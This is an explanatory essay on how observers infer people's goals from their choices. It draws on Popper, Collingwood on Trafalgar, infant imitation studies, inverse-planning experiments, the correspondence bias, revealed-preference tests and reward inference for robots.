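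Karl Popper thought that the assumption was a factual claim, and a false one, but that social scientists should keep it anyway. In *The Rationality Principle*, Popper (1967) argued that they explain events by building a model of a typical situation, including the aims and knowledge of the people in it. They then need a principle for how those people act, just as a model of the solar system needs Newton's laws for how the planets move. Popper's principle is that people act appropriately to their situation as they see it. He gave a counterexample to it, a flustered driver trying desperately to park when there are no spaces.

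If an explanation fails, Popper recommends revising the model of the situation and keeping the rationality principle. We already know that the principle is not strictly true, so we learn more by finding out that we misjudged someone's aims or information. He also thought that the principle was usually close enough to the truth that a serious failure would be due mainly to the model, and that abandoning the principle would make explanations arbitrary. He applied the method even to a madman, whose actions may be appropriate to a situation that exists only in his mind.

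This policy could easily mislead an observer who wants to know one person's goal. If a player blunders and the observer never blames the player's reasoning, the observer has to invent a false belief or an unusual aim to explain the blunder. Popper could reply that he counts skill as part of the situation, so the lemonade seller's situation includes being bad at sums. But the more of an agent's weaknesses the observer moves into the situation, the less the principle rules out, and Popper already called it "almost empty".

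He also distinguished the principle from rationality as a personal attitude, meaning a readiness to correct one's beliefs. This readiness is close to Føllesdal's disposition, and people have it to different degrees.

### Nelson's plan and Villeneuve's

In *An Autobiography* (1939), the philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood argued that historians can recover a person's plan only if it succeeded. In his view, they can work out Admiral Nelson's plan at the Battle of Trafalgar because Nelson won, but not the plan of his defeated French opponent, Villeneuve.

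Collingwood held that to understand what someone did, we have to know what problem they were trying to solve, and that we find this out by working backwards from the solution. Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar worked, so they show what he was trying to do. Villeneuve never managed to carry out his plan, so historians can only guess at it from what happened to his fleet. Collingwood likewise thought that if a philosopher had failed to solve a problem, no reader could tell from the text what the problem was.

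The argument depends on several assumptions that Collingwood didn't defend, including that the winner intended what happened. Winning a battle is compatible with various goals, such as driving the enemy back into port or destroying the whole fleet. We know more about Nelson's goal because of what he said. According to *New Naval Tactics at Trafalgar* (2018), one of his captains told him before the battle that capturing fourteen ships would be a glorious result, and Nelson answered that he wouldn't be satisfied with fewer than twenty.

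Villeneuve's goal is harder to infer. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Plan of the Commencement of the Battle of Trafalgar* describes him as praying for victory but expecting defeat. *The Enemy at Trafalgar* says that a few hours before he sailed, he learned that another admiral was on the way to replace him. He may have wanted to win, to save his reputation, or both.

Collingwood's argument also assumes that the plan decided the battle and that luck and other advantages mattered little. The Past's *Nelson and Trafalgar* attributes the victory partly to seamanship and to gun crews who could load and fire two or three times as fast as the enemy. Suppose a historian thinks the British would have won with probability 0.9 under one plan Nelson might have had and 0.8 under another. The victory then favours the first plan by a factor of only about 1.1. *The Enemy at Trafalgar* holds that no French admiral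 could have avoided defeat with Villeneuve's fleet. If so, his defeat was equally probable under every plan he could have made, and so doesn't favour any of them.

So historians may learn very little about either admiral's plan from the result of the battle. They can learn more from the ships' movements, which they can study whether the fleet won or lost. For example, they can study the formation Villeneuve chose before the fighting started, even though he was later defeated.

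Collingwood's most questionable assumption is that there is no other good evidence. Nelson described his plan in a memorandum of 9–10 October 1805, less than two weeks before the battle. According to Royal Collection Trust's *Fair copy of memoranda issued by Lord Nelson regarding tactics and sailing*, he meant to attack in two columns of 16 ships and break the enemy line into two or three sections. On the day he had 27 ships, and he did attack in two columns. Historians also know something of Villeneuve's intentions. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, he had foreseen Nelson's tactics and preferred to answer them with two columns that could support each other, but he abandoned that plan for a single line.

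Collingwood thought that written orders wouldn't settle the matter, since a commander can change his mind at the last moment, as Villeneuve apparently did. The museum's account of his new plan differs from the one in *New Naval Tactics at Trafalgar*, which describes a deliberate double line with every other ship set back from its neighbours. The museum's account seems safer, but the disagreement gives Collingwood some support, because a ragged single line could look much like an intended double one.

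Victory doesn't guarantee that a plan is easy to recover, since historians misread Nelson's winning tactics for a century. The Spectator (1913) reported that a committee had gone back to the ships' logs and journals and found that a wrong theory of the battle had become so widely accepted that all the well-known models showed it, including one on board Nelson's own flagship. If certainty is the standard, the possibility that Nelson improvised his tactics at the last minute counts against Collingwood's inference about him as well.

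People often recognise failed plans in games. If a chess player lines up a queen and a bishop to threaten checkmate and the opponent blocks the attack, a spectator can still see what the player was trying to do. The spectator works out what would have happened if the opponent had missed the threat, and assumes that the player worked it out too. Similarly, if Villeneuve was a competent admiral, his preferred formation of two columns that could support each other makes sense as an answer to an enemy who meant to break the line. A historian can look for evidence of his competence in the rest of his career.

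## How do people infer goals, and do they allow for constraints?

Psychologists have tested whether people infer goals in roughly the way Bayes' rule describes, and whether they consider what the agent could have done instead. Infants and adults both seem to do this when the constraint is a visible obstacle. But adults who read an essay tend to think the writer believes it, even when they know somebody told the writer which side to take.

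### Infants and the jumping circle

Infants can't say what they think an agent wants, so researchers measure how long they look at events. In a habituation study, researchers show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, and then show changed versions of it. If the infant looks longer at one new event than at another, this suggests that the infant found it more surprising.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method to test whether infants expect agents to act rationally. In the animation, described in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), a small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. In one test event the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the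 large circle. Both 9-month-olds and 12-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump. If they had learned only how the circle moves, the straight path should have surprised them more, because it was new.

The infants' expectation is like the one Dennett described for the mouse whose bar has moved an inch. The goal stays the same, so the movement should change to suit the situation. But infants might look longer at jumps just because they are more interesting than straight lines, so the researchers needed a control condition. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) reviewed such studies with infants aged 6 to 12 months and reported that the control condition supported the original interpretation.

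Csibra and Gergely argue that the infants need only relate the action, the state it leads to, and the physical constraints, without thinking about the circle's mind. An infant who knows any two of these can work out the third. For example, an infant who sees a jump towards a target could infer that something is in the way. This simpler reasoning uses an option set and a rationality assumption, but it replaces the agent's beliefs with the infant's own view of the situation. It therefore fails when the agent is mistaken, like the office worker who takes the stairs because of an old sign on the lift. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children later extend the same reasoning by attributing beliefs and desires to the agent.

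### Switching on a lamp with one's head

A better-known experiment tested whether infants consider an adult's constraints when deciding what to copy. It followed a 1988 study in which Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with the forehead. A week later, about two-thirds of the infants used their own heads, although a hand would have been easier.

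In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király repeated the demonstration with 27 infants. The adult pretended to be cold and either held a blanket around herself with both hands or wore it loosely, leaving her hands free. Of the infants who saw her with free hands, 69% later touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those who saw her hands occupied. They concluded in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copy an unusual action only if it seems to be the most rational one available. On this account, infants who saw that the adult could have used her hands inferred that using her head had some advantage, while those who saw her hands occupied had no reason to think so and could use their own free hands.

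Several studies have replicated the effect in 12- and 14-month-olds, according to Király, Csibra and Gergely in *Beyond rational imitation*. One of them, *Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants* by Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, used a toy animal that took an unusual route to its destination, either because a barrier blocked the direct one or for no visible reason. Researchers disagree mainly about what causes the effect.

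The blanket may have distracted the infants. An adult wrapped to the neck is a strange sight, and infants looking at the blanket may miss what she does with her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) tested this with 58 infants in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more. In one, the adult wore the blanket during five minutes of play before the demonstration, so the infants could get used to it. In the other, her hands were free but she put two red smiley faces on the table.

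| Condition | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Hands free, with smiley faces | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Hands occupied | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Hands occupied, blanket already familiar | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. These infants had even more opportunity to notice that the adult couldn't use her hands, yet they copied her as often as if her hands had been free. The result with the smiley faces is weaker, because it doesn't differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

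Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2011. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are also on the table. In one condition, the adult rested her hands on the table with a ball in each, and many infants still copied the head touch even though her hands were occupied. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue that these results have other possible explanations. Paulus and colleagues' theory also doesn't explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands were under it.

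Two of the original researchers have since revised their account. Király and colleagues point out that it was unfalsifiable, because both copying and not copying counted as signs of rational reasoning. They now think that infants copy a puzzling action when an adult seems to be teaching them something. In their first experiment, with 69 infants, the adult either made eye contact and called the infant's name or ignored the infant. Infants copied the head touch more often when her hands were free, but only if she had communicated with them. Distraction doesn't easily explain this, because the blanket was the same in both cases. In a second experiment, the adult communicated but stopped just short of the lamp, so it didn't light up. Far fewer infants copied her, apparently because they needed to see what the action was for.

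Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children across two studies. They found no significant difference in how often children copied an adult's head touch when the adult's hands were visible and when a blanket covered them. About half the children copied it in a laboratory, and 42% did so at home or at day care. The adults didn't pretend to be cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less obvious. The laboratory study had only ten children in the visible-hands group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

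The lamp experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants allow for constraints. It measures what infants copy, which depends on their attention, whether they think they are being taught, and any inference they make about the adult's reasons. The jumping circle experiment is better evidence because it measures what infants expect the agent to do.

### Inverse planning in adults

Adults can report how likely they think each goal is, so researchers can compare their answers with a formula's predictions. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum built a computer model that qualitatively accounts for several of the infant findings. They tested a fuller version on adults in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

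Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions. In Baker and colleagues' model, an agent moves across a grid towards a target. Each step carries a penalty of 1, or √2 if it is diagonal, until the agent arrives. The model assumes noisy rationality and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each target is, given the steps so far.

In the first experiment, 16 adults watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a room with three targets, labelled A, B and C. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien that was heading for one of the targets and couldn't pass through walls. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each target was to be its goal.

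Target A was in the upper right corner, target B was in the lower right corner, and a wall extended upwards from the bottom of the room. When the wall was solid, an alien heading for either corner had to go round the top of it. Participants who saw an alien do this rated A and B about equally likely to be the goal. When the wall had a gap in it, they rated B much less likely after seeing the same movements, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Participants were comparing the path the alien took with one it could have taken.

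In a second experiment, another 16 adults saw each alien's whole path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings in both experiments with the predictions of four versions of the model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the model's predictions.

| What the model assumes | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
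|---|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It has one fixed goal but may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Its goal is probably whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The version in which goals can change did best. But the last version, which uses only the most recent move, did almost as well, so a correlation of 0.97 isn't by itself strong evidence for inverse planning. The two versions make similar predictions for most of the animations.

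The better evidence comes from the animations for which the versions make different predictions. In some, the alien went round a wall instead of through a gap that was a short cut to B. Its latest moves then suited A and B equally well, and the version that used only the latest move rated them about equally. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they must have remembered that the alien had not taken the short cut.

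People also seem to adjust their assumptions about how reliable an agent is. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The β that best fitted people's ratings fell from 2 to 0.5. If wasting a square lowers a step's value by 1, this makes an efficient step about 1.6 times as likely as a wasteful one, instead of 7.4 times. The participants may have assumed that the aliens were more erratic, although Baker and colleagues note that the task was also harder, which could have made people less sure of their answers.

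These experiments gave participants almost everything an observer normally has to assume. Participants could see every wall and every candidate goal, and they knew that the aliens had goals. The results show that people can combine this information sensibly when they have it, but not that they look for it when it isn't provided.

### What an agent is willing to pay

Baker and colleagues' model can infer which target an agent is heading for, but not how much the agent wants to reach it. A related theory, the naive utility calculus, covers this as well. It holds that people expect one another to choose whatever has the greatest utility, where:

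utility = reward − cost

Liu and Spelke (2016) explain the idea that agents try to get as much reward as they can at the lowest cost, given what they believe. They cite evidence that children reason about other people in this way by the age of five.

For example, suppose a visitor walks past a café and continues for another twenty minutes to reach a lake. If she is rational and knows about both, the lake must be worth more to her than the café by at least the cost of a twenty-minute walk. If she stops at the café, she may still prefer the lake, but not by enough to justify the walk. In general, someone chooses option A over option B only if:

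reward of A − reward of B ≥ cost of A − cost of B

If an agent chooses the option that takes more effort, she must value it more than the alternative, by at least enough to justify the extra effort. We can infer much less about what she values when she chooses the easier option, because she may have done so only to save effort.

The observer also has to know how hard the action is for this particular agent. Climbing four floors is easy for a colleague who is training for a mountain race, but painful for one with a sore knee. If the second colleague takes the stairs when the lift is working, she must have a stronger reason. An observer who didn't know about her knee would underestimate how much she wanted to avoid the lift or get some exercise.

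### Toys that were rare in the box

Some constraints limit the available options, so an agent may pick something because there was little else to pick. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) tested whether young children understand this. Preschoolers and 20-month-olds watched someone take five toys of the same type out of a box. They inferred the person liked that type if it was rare in the box, but not if it made up most or all of the contents.

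This inference is sensible because the evidence ratio depends on what someone with no preference would have picked. If a fifth of the toys in a large box are of one type, a person reaching in at random will take five of that type about once in 3,000 tries, compared with every time if all the toys are of that type. The children saw the same five toys taken in each case, so they must have taken account of the toys left in the box.

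### Essays for and against Castro

Adults do worse when the constraint is an instruction. In their 1965 theory of correspondent inference, Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed that people explain an act by a matching trait or attitude, such as "he voted for prohibition because he is against alcohol". People should learn most about someone from a single act if it was freely chosen and unexpected. If everybody supports prohibition, one man's vote for it doesn't show how he differs from anyone else, and if somebody forced him to vote that way, the vote shows little about him.

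Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested this theory in three experiments. In the first, 51 students at Duke University read a short exam answer about Cuba under Fidel Castro that either defended or criticised him. The exam question, printed above the answer, either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The students estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). In the second experiment, the text was the opening speech for a college debate, and either the debater or the team's adviser had chosen the side.

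| Experiment | Position taken | Rating if the writer chose it | Rating if someone else assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | For Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| First | Against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Second | For Castro | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Second | Against Castro | 22.9 | 23.7 |

The second experiment fits Jones and Davis's theory well. Most students at the time opposed Castro, so readers expected a speech against him, and whether the debater had chosen that side made almost no difference. They didn't expect a speech in his favour, and in that case having a choice made a difference of 16 points.

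But readers should have learned very little from the assigned essays. If every writer does as instructed, supporters and opponents of Castro are equally likely to write whichever essay the instructor asks for, so the evidence ratio is 1. Readers should then have given both assigned essays the same rating. Instead, their ratings differed by 21 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second. When the writers had chosen their own side, the differences were 42 and 35. Readers made some allowance for the assignment, but an assigned essay still affected their ratings about half as much as a freely chosen one.

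Readers disagreed far more about the assigned defence of Castro than about the other essays. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of their ratings was about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the others. Jones and Harris thought that some readers relied on the essay while others almost completely ignored it because its position had been assigned. Readers may also have relied on their own opinions. Among seven students in the second experiment who read an assigned speech for Castro, the correlation between their own attitude and the one they attributed to the debater was 0.93. This would fit Grandy's principle of humanity, but seven people are too few to be sure.

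Some students in the second experiment had to write an assigned essay before they read the debater's. This should have reminded them that people can argue for things they don't believe, but it made no consistent difference to their ratings.

In the third experiment, 121 men listened to a recorded speech for or against racial segregation, given by an actor with either a northern or a southern accent. They also heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of arguments he could use, so he had less to contribute than the speakers in the earlier experiments. Assigned speeches again had about half as much effect as chosen ones, for both accents. For the northern speaker, the freedom to choose mattered much more when he defended segregation, as the theory predicts. For the southern speaker, it mattered in both cases. Jones and Harris suggested that listeners had no firm expectation about him,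 since white southern students disagreed with one another about segregation.

### Did the readers make a mistake?

People tend to infer that someone's attitudes or character match their behaviour even when the situation is enough to explain it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. In a 1995 review, Gilbert and Malone treated it as a real error with several causes. Observers may overlook the constraint or underestimate how strongly it affects people. They may also see the behaviour as more extreme than it is, or draw a conclusion from the behaviour first and then fail to correct it enough.

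Walker, Smith and Vul have argued that much of it could be reasonable. Observers rarely know exactly how strong a constraint is, and if some people would have resisted it, then complying with it is evidence of something. Suppose a reader thinks that one student in five supports Castro and that every supporter would write a defence of him when told to. The conclusion then depends on how many opponents would do the same:

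| Opponents who would write the defence if told to | Probability that the writer supports Castro |
|---|---|
| All of them | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 50% |

A reader who thinks that many opponents would refuse, or would write half-heartedly, is therefore right to draw some conclusion from an assigned essay. The experimenters had also told readers that the study was about whether people can judge someone's attitudes from very limited information, which suggests that the essay contained some information about the writer's attitude.

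More recent evidence confirms that the effect exists but doesn't settle who is right. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of a later essay study by Miyamoto and Kitayama. In that replication, by the 2018 project Many Labs 2, participants based their estimates of the writer's attitude partly on the essay, as both sides would have predicted. To tell error from reasonable doubt, one has to know how strong the readers thought the constraint was.

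Jones and Harris asked readers of the assigned speech for Castro how much freedom the debater had, and the average rating was about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Readers don't seem to have thought that the debater could easily refuse. But the debater could still choose the arguments and how to put them, and a convincing defence might suggest some sympathy for Castro. Jones and Harris accepted this, and expected readers to stop inferring the speaker's attitude from the speech if somebody had simply handed the speaker a script. They still concluded that people read more into the performance than a rational analysis would justify.

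Some of the best evidence for an error comes from speeches that didn't follow the instructions. In the second experiment, some students read a balanced speech by a debater whose adviser had told him to defend Castro. They rated him as more pro-Castro (33 on average) than debaters who had attacked Castro because their adviser told them to (24). Yet an opponent of Castro has an obvious reason to avoid defending him, whereas anyone might attack him if told to. A balanced speech may suggest a balanced opinion, which would explain part of the difference in ratings.

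## How much does a choice reveal when the options were few or unknown?

Readers of the assigned essays on Castro drew conclusions about the writers from positions the writers hadn't chosen. A choice is evidence only in comparison with the agent's other options, and an observer can easily be wrong about what those were. An observer can fairly easily work out what shoppers could have bought from prices and their income. It is harder to know what someone could have done with a joystick, or which packets on a shelf a shopper noticed.

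### Where the options enter the formula

The noisy-rationality formula divides by a sum over the option set, so an option that the observer wrongly includes lowers the probability of every real one. Suppose an agent chose A, and the observer thinks the only alternative was B. The scaled value gap (β times the difference in value) is 2 in favour of the option the agent prefers. The evidence ratio for preferring A over B is then e², or about 7.4, as it was for the colleague on the stairs when β was 2.

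If B was never available, the sum contains only the term for A, so the probability of choosing A is 1 whatever the agent prefers. The true evidence ratio is therefore 1, and the observer got 7.4 only by assuming that B was available.

An observer who isn't sure whether B was available should average over both possibilities. A 10% chance that it wasn't lowers the ratio from 7.4 to 4.3, and a 50% chance lowers it to 1.7. Even with a perfect agent, the ratio can't exceed 10 if B is unavailable one time in ten, because one in ten agents who prefer B will take A anyway.

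### What purchases reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working out what people prefer from what they buy. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the one she bought. The approach, called revealed preference, can also show that a shopper's choices contradict one another. Suppose she spends 100 a week on apples and bread:

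| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | Cost of this bundle in the other week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 apples, 40 loaves | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 apples, 20 loaves | 80 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 bundle and had 20 left over, so she seems to prefer the week 1 bundle. In week 2 she seems to prefer the week 2 bundle, for the same reason. If her tastes haven't changed and she would always like more food, then in at least one week she didn't choose the best bundle she could afford.

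Her purchases break the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If someone's purchases show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she prefers one bundle to another, GARP requires that she never buy the less preferred bundle when the preferred one would have cost less than she spent.

Afriat's theorem (1967) establishes that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the shopper could have been maximising the same payoff function every time, where more is better. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that GARP therefore captures everything this kind of rationality implies about the purchases, so if a shopper passes, no other test of the same data can show that she was irrational.

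The theorem needs a condition such as "more is better". *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) notes that a constant payoff function fits every list of purchases, just as the all-zero goal fits every strategy. Economists usually exclude constant payoff functions by assuming that, for any bundle, the shopper would prefer some slightly different one.

If we assume that more is better, a choice can also reveal preferences about bundles that weren't on offer. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) uses this assumption in a test of children's choices. If a child chooses some bundle over four of one item and two of another, she must also prefer the bundle she chose to three and two, even if three and two wasn't an option.

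A shopper can pass the test of consistency without revealing much about what she wants. Suppose she buys 80 apples and 10 loaves in week 1, and 10 apples and 80 loaves in week 2. Each bundle would have cost 170 in the other week, more than she spent, so she never chose one when she could have bought the other. Her purchases therefore don't show which bundle she prefers.

### Shoppers who choose at random

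In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that people's constraints can make them look rational when they aren't. Economists expect people to buy less of something when its price rises. Peck (2004) explains that Becker derived this result for two kinds of irrational consumer, those who try to keep buying what they bought before and those who choose at random.

Suppose a buyer spends exactly 100 on two goods and is equally likely to pick any point on her budget line. If the first good has a price of 1, she can buy anything from 0 to 100 units of it, and she buys 50 on average. If its price is 2, she can buy at most 50 units, and she buys 25 on average. Her average purchase halves when the price doubles, even though she pays no attention to prices.

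A buyer who deliberately spends half her money on each good would also buy 50 units and then 25. An economist who sees only a large crowd's average purchases can't tell the two kinds of buyer apart, but one who follows individuals can, because the deliberate buyer gets exactly 50 units whenever the price is 1, while the random buyer's purchases vary widely.

Constraints also affect consumers who stick to their habits. Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that a price change puts some combinations of goods out of reach, so consumers as a whole buy less of whatever has become relatively expensive. He also reports the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because Becker's argument takes prices as given and assumes that consumers accept them. The objection matters for explaining how markets work, but it matters much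 less to someone trying to infer one shopper's goal, who can look at the prices.

Some economists have used Becker's model to defend rational choice theory, arguing that consumers behave as if they were rational even if they aren't. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* considers this defence weak. It doesn't help with goal inference, because an observer who assumes that a buyer who chooses at random is rational may predict average sales correctly but will attribute to her a preference she doesn't have.

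### How often would a random shopper pass?

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used Becker's random consumers to measure how demanding a consistency test is. The method is to simulate buyers who choose at random, given the prices and budgets that the real shoppers faced, and count how many violate GARP. If few do, passing the test is weak evidence of rationality.

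With the apples and bread, a random buyer violates GARP only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper item in both weeks. This has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so she passes 89% of the time. A perfectly consistent shopper always passes, so passing favours consistency over random choice by a factor of only about 1.1.

Laboratory tests can do better because they use more budgets. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied Bronars's method to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and someone else. In the other, they chose between gambles, where a larger prize meant a smaller chance of winning it. The last column gives the evidence ratio that a pass provides for a perfectly consistent participant over a random one.

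| Experiment | Random choosers who violate GARP | Real participants who did | Evidence ratio from passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing money | 75% | 9% | 4 |
| Gambles | 91% | 44% | 11 |

Random choice isn't always a good comparison, because real people's choices tend to cluster. If two budget lines cross far from where people choose, they are unlikely to fail the test, even if random choosers often do. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also create artificial participants by mixing real participants' choices. In an example with two people and two budgets, about 12% of random choosers would violate GARP, compared with either 25% or none of the artificial participants, depending on where the two people's choices lie. If the budget lines don't cross, nobody can fail, so passing is uninformative, as is a move in a Nim position where every move loses.

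Adding more goods makes the choice harder, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a two-budget example in which 82% of all possible pairs of choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) when there are two goods, and 95% do when there are three. They also simulated buyers who chose at random, using prices that varied about as much as those in grocery data from 2,100 Denver households. More than 90% of buyers making ten purchases passed once there were nine goods, and 95% of those making 50 purchases passed once there were 20.

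A buyer who chooses at random among many goods usually spreads her money fairly evenly. She contradicts herself only if she concentrates her spending on goods that were cheaper on another occasion, and this is less likely to happen by chance when there are more goods. A supermarket sells thousands of goods, so a shopper's grocery receipts could easily pass a consistency test whether or not she was maximising anything.

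In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper who passes a test of rationality based on ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They show how to calculate how many purchases are enough to detect a given departure from rationality, provided the shopper's choices change smoothly with prices.

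Researchers have applied the same test to language models. According to Andrews, a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on an index where consistent choices score 1, higher than people scored in similar experiments. These tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews suggests that richer tests might be more demanding, but Crawford and Tian's results imply that they would need more budgets, since adding goods alone would usually make the test easier to pass. Andrews also warns that a model can be perfectly consistent in pursuing a terrible objective.

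### Options the agent never noticed

Prices and income show what a shopper could afford, but she may not have considered all of it. Economists and marketing researchers call the options someone considers their consideration set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shop that sells two packets of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, while the other looks dull but is cheaper and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

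In the formula, an option the agent didn't notice is the same as one that wasn't available. We can't tell from the shelf which packets she noticed, but changing what is on it may help. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay show how in *Revealed Attention* (2012), assuming that removing an option someone hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices.

Suppose the shop also sells cashews, and the shopper switches to them when the dull packet of peanuts is gone. If she had never noticed the dull packet, removing it would have changed nothing, so she must have noticed it. She therefore chose the flashy packet over the dull one, and the robot was right about her. If she instead keeps buying the flashy packet, the observer can't tell whether she rejected the dull one or overlooked it.

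### When the menu changes the meaning of a choice

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest whose choices look inconsistent. She politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit bowl, though she would have taken one if there had been two. Economists usually assume that removing an option someone didn't choose won't change what they do choose, but here removing the second apple stops her from taking the first.

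The guest's choices follow the same pattern as those of the shopper who switched to cashews, so the same reasoning would lead an observer to conclude that she noticed both apples and preferred the one she took. But she may think the apples are equally good. She wants an apple, but not enough to be the person who takes the last one.

Sen also pointed out that a menu can give the chooser information. Someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but decline if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She likes tea as much as before, but the offer of cocaine has changed her beliefs about her host.

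An observer can make the guest's choices consistent again by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there is another" as different options. This is reasonable because she cares about the difference. But if the observer redescribes every option in terms of its menu, no two choices can contradict each other. The observer therefore has to decide which differences between menus an agent could plausibly care about, and can't do so from the choices alone.

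### Which mistakes about the options do the most harm?

Sometimes nobody lists the options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives the example of someone who switches off a robot. She could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that she preferred stopping it to letting it continue. When someone demonstrates a task, her options are all the demonstrations she could have given, and the robot has to guess what those were.

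Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of guess in four small grid worlds containing patches of lava and a goal square. A simulated person chose the best path available to her, and a robot inferred from her choice how she felt about lava and long journeys. Sometimes the robot was wrong about which paths she could choose from. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the robot then did by the person's standards than it would have done if it had known her options. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

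They classified the mistakes by whether the robot had left out real options, added unreal ones, or both, and by whether the person could have taken the best path on either list.

| Could the person take the best path? | The robot's mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added unreal options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added unreal options | 0.228 |
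| No | Both | 2.059 |

When the person could take the best path, the mistakes did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average harm is exactly zero if the person would choose the same path from either option set, and if the robot is as likely to have set A while the person has set B as the reverse. Swapping the two sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. The theorem covers only the average, so individual mistakes can still be harmful.

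The last row contains the cases in which the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. In one of them, the person had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of options left out her other path and included shorter ones with less lava. Her path was the longest on the list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys. With a longer list that included both of her paths, the robot correctly inferred that she disliked lava, but still inferred that she liked long journeys.

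Each row averages only 24 simulated cases. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often did equally well with the wrong list. The average in the last row is high because a few cases had very large regret, up to 24.7.

In a fifth grid world, the researchers gave the person a more realistic limitation. She considered only paths that ended at the goal square, because people tend to assume they should finish at a goal. The robot also considered one path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Since she hadn't considered that path, she demonstrated a long one that crossed lava, and the robot took this as evidence that she preferred it. The extra path produced a regret of 0.67.

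### Is it safer to assume too few options or too many?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer should lean towards a large option set, because this makes the disastrous kind of mistake less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend leaning towards a small one. In the main example of their paper, *I Know What You Meant*, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so difficult that her best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee.

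To put numbers on this, suppose the robot thinks that she wants either to keep the coffee in the cup or to spill it, and each quarter of a cup spilled changes the scaled value by 1. What it should conclude depends on what it thinks she could have done:

| Amounts the robot thinks she could have spilled | P(spills 75%, if she wants it upright) | P(spills 75%, if she wants to spill it) | Evidence ratio |
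|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (the truth) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 for upright |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 7.4 for spilling |
| Only 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

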